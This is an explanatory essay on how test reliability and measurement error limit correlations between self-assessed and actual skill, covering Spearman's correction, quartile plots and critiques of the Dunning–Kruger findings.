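# How test reliability limits what correlations between self-assessed and actual skill can show

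## Test scores, self-assessments and reliability

To study how well people know their own abilities, researchers usually collect each person's estimate of their own skill and their score on a test of it, then compare the two across a group. Psychologists have made such comparisons for logic, grammar, humour, creativity and the understanding of science, and they still disagree about whether people in general judge themselves well or badly. The disagreement is partly about the tests, because a test score is also only an estimate of skill, and errors in either estimate can distort the comparison.

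Suppose a class takes a 20-question test of logical reasoning, each student then guesses how many questions they answered correctly, and the guesses are almost unrelated to the scores. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reports a similar result for 45 undergraduates from one psychology course at Cornell University. Each student gave three self-assessments, whose correlations with the test scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. None of the correlations differed significantly from zero.

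The weak correlation could mean that the students had little idea how well they reasoned, or that the test measured their ability poorly. Twenty questions are a small sample of logic problems, and a student may guess a few correctly or happen to get the kind she finds hardest. If such luck changes many scores by two or three questions, and the students are fairly similar in ability, then luck determines much of their ranking on the test. Even if every student knew their own ability exactly, their self-assessments would then correlate only weakly with their scores. A researcher needs to know how much luck affected the scores before choosing between these explanations.

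### True score, measurement error and reliability

Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats every observed score as a sum:

X = T + E

X is the score the student got, T is her true score and E is the measurement error. The true score is the average she would get over many equivalent versions of the test, and the error is the gap between that average and her score on the version she took. Nobody observes a true score. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that researchers define it by deciding what may change from one version to the next. Usually the questions may change, but perhaps also the day of testing or the person who marks the answers. Traub and Rowley (1991) point out that "error" here means uncertainty, not that anyone made a mistake. Harvill (1991), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Standard Error of Measurement*,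 gives guessing as an example. Lucky guesses put a score above the true score and unlucky ones put it below, and over many versions the two cancel.

A person's true score on a test can reflect more than the skill being tested. If a logic test has long, wordy questions, a slow reader loses marks on every version of it. Those losses don't average out across versions, so they lower her true score, although they have little to do with logic. Harvill makes the same point about skill at taking tests. A student may therefore judge her reasoning correctly and still get a different result from a very reliable test, because the test partly measures something else.

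Reliability is the share of the variance in a group's scores that comes from true scores:

Reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from the group's mean. If errors are random and unrelated to true scores, the variance of the observed scores equals the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors, or Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability then ranges from 0, where all differences between scores come from random error, to 1, where none of them do.

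Take a 100-point test on which a group's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the variance is 100. If the reliability is 0.84, then 84 of that 100 comes from true scores and 16 from error. The square root of 16 is 4, and this is the standard error of measurement, the typical size of an error in points. A formula gives it directly:

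Standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 10 × √0.16 = 4 points

If a student's true score is 70 and errors follow a normal curve, about two-thirds of her scores on equivalent versions of the test would fall between 66 and 74, and about 95% between 62 and 78. Even if she knows her level exactly and predicts a score of 70, her result will miss that prediction by more than 4 points roughly one time in three. A researcher who treats the result as her true score will then record a misjudgement that she did not make.

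The best estimate of a student's true score is closer to the group's mean than her observed score is. Suppose she scores 60 in a group whose mean is 70. Low scorers include more people who had bad luck than people who had good luck, so the best estimate of her true score is above 60. The formula that Harvill gives puts it at 70 + 0.84 × (60 − 70) = 61.6, with a two-thirds range of about 58 to 65. Simply taking 4 points either side of her observed score would give 56 to 64. This simpler method causes little error when the test is reliable and the score is near the mean. It causes more error for extreme scores, which self-assessment researchers discuss most.

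The 4-point figure is also an average over the whole score range. Harvill describes 1985 work by Feldt and two colleagues, who found that the standard error was largest in the middle of the range, where it was often more than twice its minimum.

Short tests do worse than this example. For a moderately difficult test, Harvill estimates the standard error, in questions, as 0.45 times the square root of the number of questions, a rule of thumb based on Lord's 1959 analysis of 50 tests. For 20 questions, that is about 2 questions, or 10 points on a percentage scale. The test's reliability also depends on how much the students differ from each other. If their scores have a standard deviation of 4 questions, the total variance is 16, the error variance is 4 and the reliability is 0.75. If the students are more alike and the standard deviation is 2.5 questions, the reliability of the same test falls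 to 0.36.

A test's reliability therefore depends on who takes it, and on where and when they take it, as Revelle and Condon write in *Reliability from α to ω*. A figure from a broad national sample may not hold for one course at a selective university. Kruger and Dunning described the source and length of their logic test but gave no reliability for it, so readers cannot know whether its reliability in that class was closer to 0.75 or to 0.36.

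### Kinds of self-assessment

Studies also differ in whether they ask people to estimate a raw score or a rank. "How many of the 20 questions did you get right?" concerns the student alone, while "What percentage of your classmates did you beat?" also requires her to judge her classmates. The same students can be accurate about their scores and overconfident about their ranks. Kruger and Dunning's students guessed on average that they had answered 13.3 questions correctly, and the true average was 12.9, a difference well within chance. Yet on average they placed their test performance at the 61st percentile of the class, where the average has to be about the 50th. Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues (2017), in *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations*, suspect that people who know little about others' performance give a rank that expresses self-esteem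 more than an estimate of competence. A simpler possibility is that the students knew how they had done and wrongly assumed that others had found the test harder.

A student who estimates her score before a test can rely only on her general sense of her ability. Afterwards, she can also draw on her experience of answering the questions. That should help her estimate her score, but it complicates the comparison with true scores. If three of the problems happened to be of a kind she had practised, she will know it, and her estimate will reflect some of the same luck as her score.

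In *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) report two studies, with 425 and 317 participants, who invented unusual uses for everyday objects such as bricks. Participants assessed themselves before and after the task, and judges rated the creativity of their ideas. When participants rated their own creativity without comparing themselves with other people, the correlation with the judges' ratings rose from 0.20 before the task to 0.31 after it in the first study, and from 0.14 to 0.23 in the second. The gain is modest, and Lebuda and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found little or no difference between correlations for self-assessments made before and after a task.

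Self-assessments can also be global, based on a single broad question, or granular, averaging answers to many narrow ones. A knowledge survey is granular because it asks people how well they could do each of many specific tasks. Self-assessments contain measurement error too, since the same student might say 13 today and 15 tomorrow, and averaging many answers reduces this error. Nuhfer and colleagues used a 25-item knowledge survey with a reliability of 0.93, matched item by item to a science literacy test with a reliability of 0.84.

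Their results for 329 undergraduates with no commitment to a science major show how much the form of the question can matter:

| Self-assessment or score | Average |
|---|---|
| Global prediction, from a short description of the test | 71.0% |
| Knowledge survey on the test's 25 tasks | 63.9% |
| Global prediction, after the knowledge survey | 65.8% |
| Actual test score | 63.9% |
| Global estimate, after the test | 64.7% |

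A researcher who had asked only the first question would have reported that these students overestimated themselves by 7 points. The knowledge survey showed no overestimation. Most of the improvement probably came from students seeing what the test involved, rather than from the survey's granular format, because the second global prediction was also a single question and came within 2 points of the actual average.

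### Comparing the two measures

Researchers compare self-assessments with scores in two ways. The first is the correlation across people, which shows whether those who rate themselves higher also tend to score higher. It does not depend on the general level of the ratings. If every student overestimated their score by exactly three questions, the correlation would be 1. Researchers want to measure insight, the correlation between self-assessments and true scores, but they can directly calculate only the correlation with observed scores. Measurement error in either the self-assessments or the scores pulls this correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation.

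The second way is to subtract the observed score from the self-assessment. The result is called overestimation, and it is positive when people rate themselves too highly. A group can do well on this measure even if its self-assessments hardly correlate with its scores. This happened in Kruger and Dunning's class, which overestimated its raw scores by only 0.4 of a question on average.

Subtraction also needs both measures to be on the same scale, and Nuhfer and colleagues warn that many studies subtract measures that do not match. In one self-assessment from the creativity studies, participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed that they could come up with creative ideas, and Lebuda and colleagues compared the result with each person's percentile rank. Somebody who sets the slider at 60 has not claimed to beat 60% of other people, so the difference between the two numbers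 is hard to interpret. The correlation does not have this problem because it needs no common scale.

Researchers usually average overestimation within four groups instead of reporting it for each person. They show the results in a quartile plot, the kind of graph that Kruger and Dunning made famous. For example, 12 students might take a 20-question test and then guess their scores. The researcher would rank the students by test score, divide them into four groups of three, and average the scores and the guesses within each group.

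| Quartile | Scores | Guesses, in the same order | Average score | Average guess | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 7, 8, 9 | 12, 15, 9 | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Second | 10, 11, 12 | 10, 16, 13 | 11 | 13 | +2 |
| Third | 13, 14, 15 | 15, 11, 16 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Top | 16, 17, 18 | 13, 17, 15 | 17 | 15 | −2 |

The plot shows two lines across the four quartiles. The line for scores rises from 8 to 17, while the line for guesses rises only from 12 to 15, and the two meet in the third quartile. The lowest scorers overestimate themselves most and the highest scorers not at all, which is the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

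Because the plot shows only averages, readers can't see that the third student in the bottom quartile guessed her score exactly. They also can't see the correlation between guesses and scores, which is 0.47 in this class. For such reasons, Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues prefer a scatterplot with one dot for each person (*Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*, 2016).

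Many published quartile plots show percentile ranks instead of raw scores. The bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile and the top quarter about the 88th, so the line for actual performance looks much the same in every study, and only the line for self-assessments can vary.

In either version, the researcher sorts students into quartiles by their test scores and subtracts those same scores from their guesses. Bad luck on the test makes a student more likely to land in the bottom quartile and also makes her guess look too high.

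### The main views

Researchers draw four main conclusions from such correlations and plots.

- **Self-assessments are mostly noise.** On this view, which Nuhfer and colleagues attribute to papers that Porter published in 2012 and 2013, what people say about their competence has no meaningful relationship to what they can do.
- **Low skill hides itself.** Kruger and Dunning argue that people who lack a skill also lack the means to see that they lack it, and this claim is the Dunning–Kruger explanation of the pattern.
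- **Noise makes the pattern.** Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, reproduce the pattern from random errors on a scale with a floor and a ceiling, and conclude that it needs no psychological cause.
- **Good instruments show fair accuracy.** Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026), in *Unskilled but Aware of It*, compared 11,229 science literacy scores with the test-takers' own estimates and found that at least 90% of participants judged themselves imperfectly but reasonably well.

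Some researchers hold more than one of these views. Nuhfer and Fleisher, for instance, also regard the Dunning–Kruger pattern as an illusion that probability produces. But one can hold either view without the other, since noise could produce the pattern just as easily in people who knew very little about themselves.

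## Weak correlations: poor self-knowledge or weak measures

Anyone who doubts that people know their own abilities can cite decades of weak correlations between self-assessments and measured performance. *Measuring Self-assessment* (Ward, Gruppen and Regehr, 2002) describes a 1989 review by Falchikov and Boud of 44 higher-education studies, in subjects from law to engineering, that compared students' self-assessments with an outside measure of their performance. The correlations averaged 0.39 and ranged from −0.05 to 0.82. In Gordon's 1991 review of the health professions, six of the studies asked trainees for an overall judgement of their work over a long period, and the highest correlation among those six was 0.32.

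*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014), the broadest summary, averages 22 meta-analyses and reports a correlation of 0.29 between self-assessed and actual skill. One of the 22, by Mabe and West (1982), also found 0.29, from 267 correlations in 55 studies. Another, *How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011), pools 154 correlations between self-estimated and tested cognitive ability and reports 0.33. The highest of the 22 averages was 0.63, for competence in a language, and the lowest was 0.09, for nonverbal skills such as telling from someone's gaze whether they are lying. The other 20 lay between 0.15 and 0.39. The meta-analyses agree closely, but some may share studies, so they can't be counted as 22 independent results.

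A correlation of 0.29 is not much use for judging individuals. If both measures follow normal curves and we pick two people at random, the one who rates herself higher will also have the higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Colleges often ask students how much they have learned during their studies, and the education researcher Stephen Porter is even more sceptical about this kind of self-assessment. In *Self-Reported Learning Gains* (2013), he argues that students cannot report their learning accurately and instead construct an answer when asked. An engineering student might remember taking a lot of mathematics and answer that her quantitative skills have grown a great deal. Engineers as a group would then report larger quantitative gains than historians, as theory predicts, even if no engineer knew how much she had learned. Porter tested four predictions of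 this account on data from the Wabash National Study, a survey of American students, and found little evidence that self-reported gains were valid. *Understanding and Addressing the Challenges of Assessing College Student Growth* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion, but also describes circumstances in which such reports are somewhat more valid.

### How measurement error lowers a correlation

All these correlations involve observed scores, and measurement error lowers them. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much.

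A student's score is her true score plus an error, X = T + E. Her self-assessment has the same structure:

S = J + F

J is her settled judgement, the average answer she would give if a researcher could ask her many times. F is the gap between that average and the answer she gives today. The correlation between self-assessments and scores is their covariance, a measure of how far they vary together, divided by the square root of the product of their variances:

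Observed correlation = Cov(S, X) / √(Var(S) × Var(X))

Replacing S and X with their components splits the covariance into four parts:

Cov(S, X) = Cov(J, T) + Cov(J, E) + Cov(F, T) + Cov(F, E)

If the errors are random, they are unrelated to judgements, to true scores and to each other. The last three parts are then zero, and the errors leave the top of the fraction unchanged. They do enlarge the bottom, because Var(X) includes Var(E) and Var(S) includes Var(F). Reliability is the true variance divided by the total variance, so Var(X) equals Var(T) divided by the test's reliability, and Var(S) equals Var(J) divided by the reliability of the self-assessment. Putting these into the fraction gives Spearman's formula:

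Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of self-assessment)

The true correlation is the one between people's settled judgements of their skill and their true scores on the test. If it were 1, researchers would expect to observe a correlation equal to the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, so that square root is the ceiling on the correlation they can expect.

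When a test has a reliability of zero, the highest expected correlation between students' self-assessments and their scores is also zero, because the scores differ only by luck, which students can't predict from knowing their own ability. This is true even if the students differ greatly in how well they reason and each knows exactly where she stands. A researcher would be wrong to treat the result as evidence of poor self-knowledge, because it would be expected at any level of self-knowledge.

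With any higher reliability, a researcher can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling, which is Spearman's correction for attenuation. She can also divide by the square root of the test's reliability alone, which removes the test's error but keeps the error in the self-assessments. The result is insight, the correlation between true scores and the self-assessments people actually gave. Insight matters to an employer who has to rely on an applicant's single answer. The true correlation is the better measure of how well people know themselves, since a careless answer on one day does not lower it.

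How much the correction matters for Kruger and Dunning's logic test depends on the test's reliability, which is unknown but could plausibly have been 0.75 or 0.36. If the self-assessments had a reliability of 0.6, the ceiling on the observed correlation is 0.67 or 0.46, respectively. The highest correlation in the class, 0.19, then becomes 0.28 or 0.41 after correction. Neither is strong, but 0.41 is far from the near-total ignorance of one's own skill that the uncorrected figure suggests.

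The derivation depends on the two errors being unrelated. In *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, a paper on measurement in biology, Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) also consider errors that two measurements share. For example, if a technician makes a mistake in preparing a blood sample, every reading from that sample may be off in the same direction. A self-assessment made after a test can similarly share an error with the score, since students may know that they were lucky with the questions. Cov(F, E) is then positive, the observed correlation is too high as a measure of how well students know their general level, and Spearman's correction magnifies the excess.

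Self-assessments made before the test avoid this problem, though the timing seems to matter little on average. In four meta-analyses that allowed the comparison, Zell and Krizan found a mean correlation of 0.27 for self-assessments made before the test and 0.29 for those made after. They suggest that people who already think poorly of themselves find a test harder than others with the same score do, which may cancel out whatever they learn from taking it.

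### Whether weak measures could explain everything

A defender of self-knowledge might argue that people judge themselves very well but bad measurement hides it. By Spearman's formula, a true correlation of 1 would appear as 0.3 only if the ceiling were 0.3, which means the two reliabilities would have to multiply to 0.09. The table shows the true correlation that an observed correlation of 0.3 would imply with better and worse measures.

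| Reliability of test | Reliability of self-assessment | Ceiling | True correlation if 0.3 is observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Few researchers would knowingly use a test as poor as the one in the last row. If the test's reliability were 0.8, perfect self-knowledge could produce such a weak correlation only if the reliability of the self-assessments were as low as 0.11. People would then give almost unrelated answers if asked the same question twice, and it would be odd to say they had a settled and accurate view of their own ability. The middle rows are more realistic, and in those cases self-knowledge could easily be better than the correlation suggests but still far from perfect.

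Actual corrections have made less difference than these rows suggest. Ten of the 22 meta-analyses gave correlations both with and without a correction for measurement error, and Zell and Krizan found that the correction raised the average from 0.27 to 0.35. These figures imply a typical ceiling of about 0.77, but the ceiling would have to be 0.27 for the uncorrected average to reflect perfect self-knowledge. The corrections depend on estimates of reliability, and Zell and Krizan complain that meta-analyses often report too little about error in the performance measures. Still, those estimates would have to be very wrong for an accurate correction to bring the average close to 1.

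The argument that weak measures explain weak correlations is strongest when the outside measure is another person's opinion. In one orthopaedic training programme that Ward and colleagues cite, supervisors rated residents at the end of a rotation, and the mean reliability between raters was only 0.27. The supervisors had seen the residents in different places doing different work, and rated them from memory. Reliability was much higher when raters watched a short, structured interview with a patient, reaching 0.70 in one study and 0.94 in another.

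The theoretical upper limit on how well students' self-assessments can correlate with expert ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. Ward and colleagues give the limit as the reliability itself. For the orthopaedic residents, the reliability is 0.27 and the limit is 0.52. The limit is higher because a resident who knew her true level would agree with a supervisor better than a second error-prone supervisor would. The 0.27 is still a useful benchmark, since self-ratings that correlated 0.27 with a supervisor's ratings would agree with them about as well as a second supervisor's ratings would. Gordon's highest correlation for overall self-assessments, 0.32, looks less damning beside that, although one programme's reliability may not hold for the others.

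Porter's evidence has a similar weakness, because gains in learning are harder to measure than skill at a single moment. Suppose a college tests students at the start and end of a course. Both tests have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.8, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6. Each test then has a variance of 100, of which 20 is error, and the variance of the gains is 100 + 100 − 2 × 60 = 80. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of the true variance but keeps both errors, so 40 of that 80 is error and the reliability falls to 0.5. Even if students knew and reported their gains exactly, their reports would correlate at only 0.71 with the measured gains. Students must also remember how much they knew at the start, which judging their present skill doesn't require. Porter may well be right about self-reported gains, but that is weak evidence about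 other self-assessments.

Spearman's formula corrects only for random error, not for differences that may arise because self-assessments and scores concern different things. Ward and colleagues cite studies in which clinical supervisors stressed knowledge and reasoning while medical students put more weight on other abilities. Both groups could be perfectly consistent and still disagree. In Zell and Krizan's comparison, self-assessments of a specific ability correlated 0.28 with performance, and global ones only 0.18. Asking about the skill being tested helps, though 0.28 is still low.

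People also use rating scales differently. Ward and colleagues imagine four students whom an expert rates 7, 5, 3 and 1 out of 7. Every student gives herself a 5, so the self-ratings don't show who is better. Yet when each student rates the whole group, all four put everyone in the right order. The best student avoids the top of the scale, and the weakest rates everyone near the upper end. If the students would give the same ratings again, their self-ratings are consistent, and correcting for random error cannot recover what they know. Spearman's estimate of the true correlation can therefore still understate self-knowledge.

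Language learning may show what happens when these conditions improve. Learners get constant feedback, and researchers usually check their skills with objective tests. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* covers 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and reports an overall correlation of 0.466. The correlation varied with the number of items in the self-assessment and with its reliability, as Spearman's formula predicts. It also varied with whether learners had criteria for judging themselves and whether they had training, so measurement quality was not the only influence.

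Unreliable measures probably explain part of the weak correlations in the reviews, and mismatched questions and scales explain some more. Together they make the sceptical reading of an average correlation of 0.29 too harsh. The corrected figures still don't support the idea that people in general know their abilities almost perfectly.

### Sampling error and the risks of correction

A correlation from a small group is also uncertain because another group of the same size would give a different one. If 50 people yield a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.53. For the highest correlation in Kruger and Dunning's class of 45, it runs from about −0.11 to 0.46. That upper value is also the ceiling on the correlation for the less reliable version of their test, so on the most generous assumptions, their result is compatible with the students knowing their ability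 perfectly.

Chance differences between samples explain only about a quarter of the variance in the correlations that studies report. Mabe and West's 267 correlations had a standard deviation of 0.25. They came from 14,811 people, or about 55 per correlation, and with groups of that size sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of roughly 0.12. The rest of the variance must come from differences between the studies, such as the skills covered, the people tested or the quality of the measures.

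Correcting a correlation for unreliability removes a bias but adds no information about the people tested. It makes the correlation larger and widens the interval in the same proportion. For the same 50 people, with a test reliability of 0.6 and a self-assessment reliability of 0.5, the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.55. The interval now runs from 0.04 to 0.97, which covers everything from almost no self-knowledge to almost perfect self-knowledge.

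Spearman's correction can even give impossible results. Matzke, Ly and colleagues (2014), in *Accounting for Measurement Error and the Attenuation of the Correlation*, invent a study of ten people in which two measures with reliabilities of 0.65 and 0.39 correlate −0.57. The correction turns this into −1.13, although no correlation can be below −1. Such results can also occur with larger samples and realistic data. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation based on realistic values from tasks in which people must suppress a habitual response. The true correlation was 0.80, and the corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

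Researchers also have to estimate the reliabilities. If an estimate is too low, the corrected correlation will be too high. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, shows that the usual confidence interval for a corrected correlation leaves out the uncertainty in these estimates, and gives a formula that includes it. In one of Moss's examples, two five-item scales with reliabilities of 0.5 correlate 0.6, and every estimate comes from 100 people. The corrected correlation is 1.2. The usual interval, cut off at 1, starts at 0.95, while Moss's starts at 0.84. In Moss's simulations with non-normal data, low reliabilities and a high true correlation, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 52% to 82% of the time.

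Matzke and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that keeps the corrected correlation between −1 and 1 and allows the size of the measurement error to differ from person to person. They also note that psychologists seldom correct correlations for this error. Only one of 28 articles that reported correlations in the 2012 volume of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* did so. Readers usually have to choose between an uncorrected figure that is probably too low and a correction of their own that may be too high.

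### What well-matched measures show

Nuhfer and colleagues think that studies with unreliable or mismatched instruments have given self-assessment a bad reputation. Their data come from 1,154 people, ranging from first-year students to professors, who took the science literacy test and its matching knowledge survey. The reliabilities of these two instruments, 0.84 and 0.93, limit the correlation expected between them to √(0.84 × 0.93) = 0.88.

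In the 2016 analysis of these data, the correlation across people was 0.60, about twice the average in the large reviews. Dividing by the ceiling gives a true correlation of about 0.68. Because the sample is so large, the 95% interval for the corrected figure is narrow, from about 0.64 to 0.72 if the reliabilities are right. If two of these people are picked at random, the one with the higher settled judgement will have the higher true score about 74% of the time. That is fair self-knowledge, but it leaves more than half of the variance in true scores unexplained.

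The matched questions probably contribute more to this result than the wide range of skill in the group. Participants judged whether they could do 25 described tasks, which is easier than judging how good one is at science in general, and then did those tasks. Including both first-year students and professors widens the range of skill, which tends to raise correlations. But this doesn't seem to be the main reason for the result, because Nuhfer and colleagues found similar correlations among novices alone and among professors alone.

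The ceiling on the correlation depends on both instruments' reliabilities and always lies between them, so a correlation of 0.86 would be possible here even though the test's reliability is 0.84. Nuhfer and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the less reliable instrument, here the test, limits the strength of the correlation. It does set a limit, but that limit is the square root of its reliability. Even with a perfectly reliable survey, the ceiling would be √0.84 = 0.92.

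A single correlation also can't show whether everyone is moderately accurate or most people are very accurate and a few are badly wrong. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up group of 120 trainees, in which 100 judge themselves perfectly and the other 20 lower the correlation for the whole group. Nuhfer and colleagues therefore counted how many people made errors of each size. They found that 66.2% of participants came within 15 points of their score on a 100-point scale, a standard that about 80% of the professors met. Another 10.5% missed by 15 to 20 points, 13% overestimated themselves by more than 20 points, and 10.3% underestimated themselves by more than 20. Only 5.3% overestimated themselves by more than 30 points, and Nuhfer and colleagues would reserve the label "unskilled and unaware of it" for this group. Some of those people may not have been trying. In a later, larger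 study, Nuhfer and Fleisher estimate that random guessing could account for nearly all the gross overestimates.

The 66.2% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Nuhfer and colleagues compare their results with random numbers, which would put at most about 18% of people within 10 points. A stricter baseline is a group whose members know the average score but nothing about themselves. Harvill's rule of thumb puts the standard error of a 25-question test at about 9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 points if the reliability is 0.84. If scores followed a normal curve, about half of all participants would come within 15 points by giving the group average as their estimate. People who knew their true scores exactly would come within 15 points about 90% of the time, missing only because of luck on the test. The actual 66% is closer to the result for guessing the average than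 to the result for perfect self-knowledge. This calculation is rough, and a smaller spread of scores would make guessing the average more accurate and the 66% less impressive.

Group averages are weaker evidence. The 448 novices overestimated their scores by 2.1 points on average, and the 69 professors underestimated theirs by 2.4. These figures count against the claim that beginners as a group are wildly overconfident. But a group's average estimate can be accurate even if its members do not know their own standing, as in Kruger and Dunning's logic class.

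### Correlations between question averages

Nuhfer has also published correlations above 0.60, but they come from a different calculation, in which each data point is a question instead of a person. For each of the 25 questions, the researcher averages the group's confidence ratings and its actual results, then correlates the two sets of averages. *Measuring Metacognitive Self-Assessment* reports correlations of 0.69 for 768 first- and second-year students, 0.77 for 831 more advanced students and 0.83 for 109 professors, after removing everyone who scored 32% or less as a probable guesser. Nuhfer concludes from the 0.69 that even novices do not appear to be "unskilled and unaware of it".

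Nuhfer and colleagues recommend such plots because averaging over many people reduces random noise. But averaging also removes the differences between people, which a study of self-knowledge is meant to examine. In a small example of this, four students take a test with ten easy, ten medium and ten hard questions, and predict how many of each kind they will get right.

| Student | Correct: easy, medium, hard | Total correct | Predicted: easy, medium, hard | Total predicted |
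|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 6 | 24 | 10, 8, 6 | 24 |
| Ben | 10, 8, 6 | 24 | 8, 6, 4 | 18 |
| Cara | 8, 6, 4 | 18 | 10, 8, 6 | 24 |
| Dev | 8, 6, 4 | 18 | 8, 6, 4 | 18 |
| Average | 9, 7, 5 | 21 | 9, 7, 5 | 21 |

The average predictions for the three kinds of question match the average results exactly, so the correlation across questions is 1. The correlation across students is 0, so the predictions don't help to tell stronger students from weaker ones. Ben and Cara differ in skill by as much as Ana and Dev do, but their predictions rank them in the wrong order.

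Suppose a student's rating of a question is her overall confidence plus how easy the question looks, and her result is her overall skill plus how easy the question is. After averaging over students, every question's rating includes the same average confidence, and every question's result includes the same average skill. Adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, so the correlation across questions depends only on how well apparent ease matches actual ease.

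Nuhfer's figures of 0.69 to 0.83 therefore show that groups know which questions are hard, which counts against the view that self-assessments are pure noise. But the groups seem to underrate the differences in difficulty. Among the novices, the fitted line had a slope of 0.32, so when they scored 10 points higher on one question than on another, their ratings were only about 3 points higher. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only 25 questions. The 95% interval around 0.69 runs from about 0.41 to 0.85 and includes the other two figures.

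Nuhfer also plotted average self-ratings against average scores for six academic ranks, from first-year students to professors, and the correlation was close to 1. Averages by rank do give some information about people, since professors rated themselves higher and scored higher than first-year students. But they can't show whether one first-year student knows that she reasons better than another. Porter's argument about engineers and historians applies here too. A fourth-year student who knew nothing about her own ability, except that older students usually do better, could give ratings that fit the same pattern.

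## The case that low skill hides itself

Kruger and Dunning's theory concerns the weakest members of a group, whose errors can be hidden by an accurate group average. It holds that people need the same knowledge to check an answer as to produce it. For example, a person needs to know the rules of grammar both to write a grammatical sentence and to notice a mistake in one. Someone who doesn't know the rules carries a double burden, because she makes mistakes and can't recognize them.

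*The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) explains why this should make people overconfident and not merely unsure. People choose the answers that look most sensible to them. A weak student therefore finishes a test with answers that all looked sensible to her, and concludes that she did reasonably well.

Kruger and Dunning limit the theory to skills that consist mainly of knowledge. A basketball coach who can't dunk can still understand the game thoroughly and know that he can't dunk. The theory also applies only if people know enough to produce an answer that seems right to them, which is why few people overrate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs.

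The theory claims that low scorers overestimate themselves, that they are worse than high scorers at judging answers, and that this weakness causes the overestimation.

### The 1999 studies

Kruger and Dunning ran four studies with Cornell undergraduates, who assessed themselves after each test. In the humour study, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and their score was the correlation between their ratings and those of professional comedians. The logic and grammar tests had 20 multiple-choice questions each, taken from exam preparation guides. The fourth study used ten logic problems about cards. The table shows where students stood on each test and where they thought they stood.

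| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual and estimated percentile | Bottom quarter: actual and estimated number correct | Top quarter: actual and estimated percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12th, 58th | No estimate asked for | Underestimated |
| Logic | 45 | 12th, 62nd | 9.6, 14.2 | 86th, 68th |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th, 61st | 9.2, 12.9 | 89th, 70th |
| Card problems | 140 | 13th, 53rd | 0.3, 5.5 | 90th, 79th |

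Over the four studies, the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed itself at the 62nd. The top quarter scored near the 87th and placed itself between the 70th and the 75th, according to the summary in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which Kruger and Dunning co-wrote. The bottom quarter overestimated itself less on the card problems, where it placed itself near the middle of the class, 40 points too high.

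Students' estimates of how many questions they got right are better evidence for the theory, because they don't depend on judging classmates. The bottom quarter overestimated its scores by about four or five questions on all three tests where students made these estimates. The top quarter was accurate on grammar but underestimated its logic scores by about three questions.

As with the logic test, Kruger and Dunning gave no reliability for students' scores on the other three tests. The only reliability they reported was for the comedians' joke ratings, which was 0.72 for eight comedians and 0.76 after they dropped one whose ratings did not agree with the others'. This describes the quality of the answer key, but it doesn't show how much a student's score would have changed with 30 different jokes.

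The published averages give a rough estimate of the other tests' reliability. On the logic test, the top and bottom quarters were 7.3 questions apart, which implies a standard deviation of about 3 if scores followed a normal curve. Harvill's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 2 questions, so error makes up about 4/9 of the variance and the reliability is a little over 0.5. The same method gives about 0.4 for grammar. At these levels, luck would have had a large effect on who landed in the bottom quarter.

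The card problems were probably more reliable. The 28 students in the top quarter all scored 10, while the 37 in the bottom quarter averaged 0.3, so the variance of the scores was at least 10.9. If luck affected each problem separately, it could add at most 2.5 to that variance, so the reliability was above 0.75. The bottom quarter's true scores would then average at most about 1.4. These students thought they had solved 5.5 problems on average, so bad luck on the test explains little of their error. But the calculation leaves out the bad luck of a student who happened to hit on the wrong method that day and would therefore have got all ten problems wrong.

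### Grading other people's tests

If low scorers can't recognise a correct answer, they should be poor judges of other people's work too. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter. Each student graded five classmates' tests by estimating how many questions each had answered correctly. The top students' estimates correlated 0.66 with the actual scores on average, and the bottom students' estimates 0.37. The bottom students were wrong by about 3.5 questions per test, compared with 1.8 for the top students.

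Test error can't produce this difference in grading ability. When researchers select groups by an unreliable score, the groups differ less in true skill than in score. With a reliability of 0.4, the 7-question gap that Kruger and Dunning observed would correspond to a true gap of only about 3 questions. That smaller gap would make the groups more alike on a second task, so people whose true scores differ by 7 questions probably differ more in grading ability than these groups did.

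But grading a grammar test is nearly the same task as taking one. The result confirms that low scorers know less grammar and that they need this knowledge to judge answers. It does not show that their lack of knowledge inflated their opinion of themselves.

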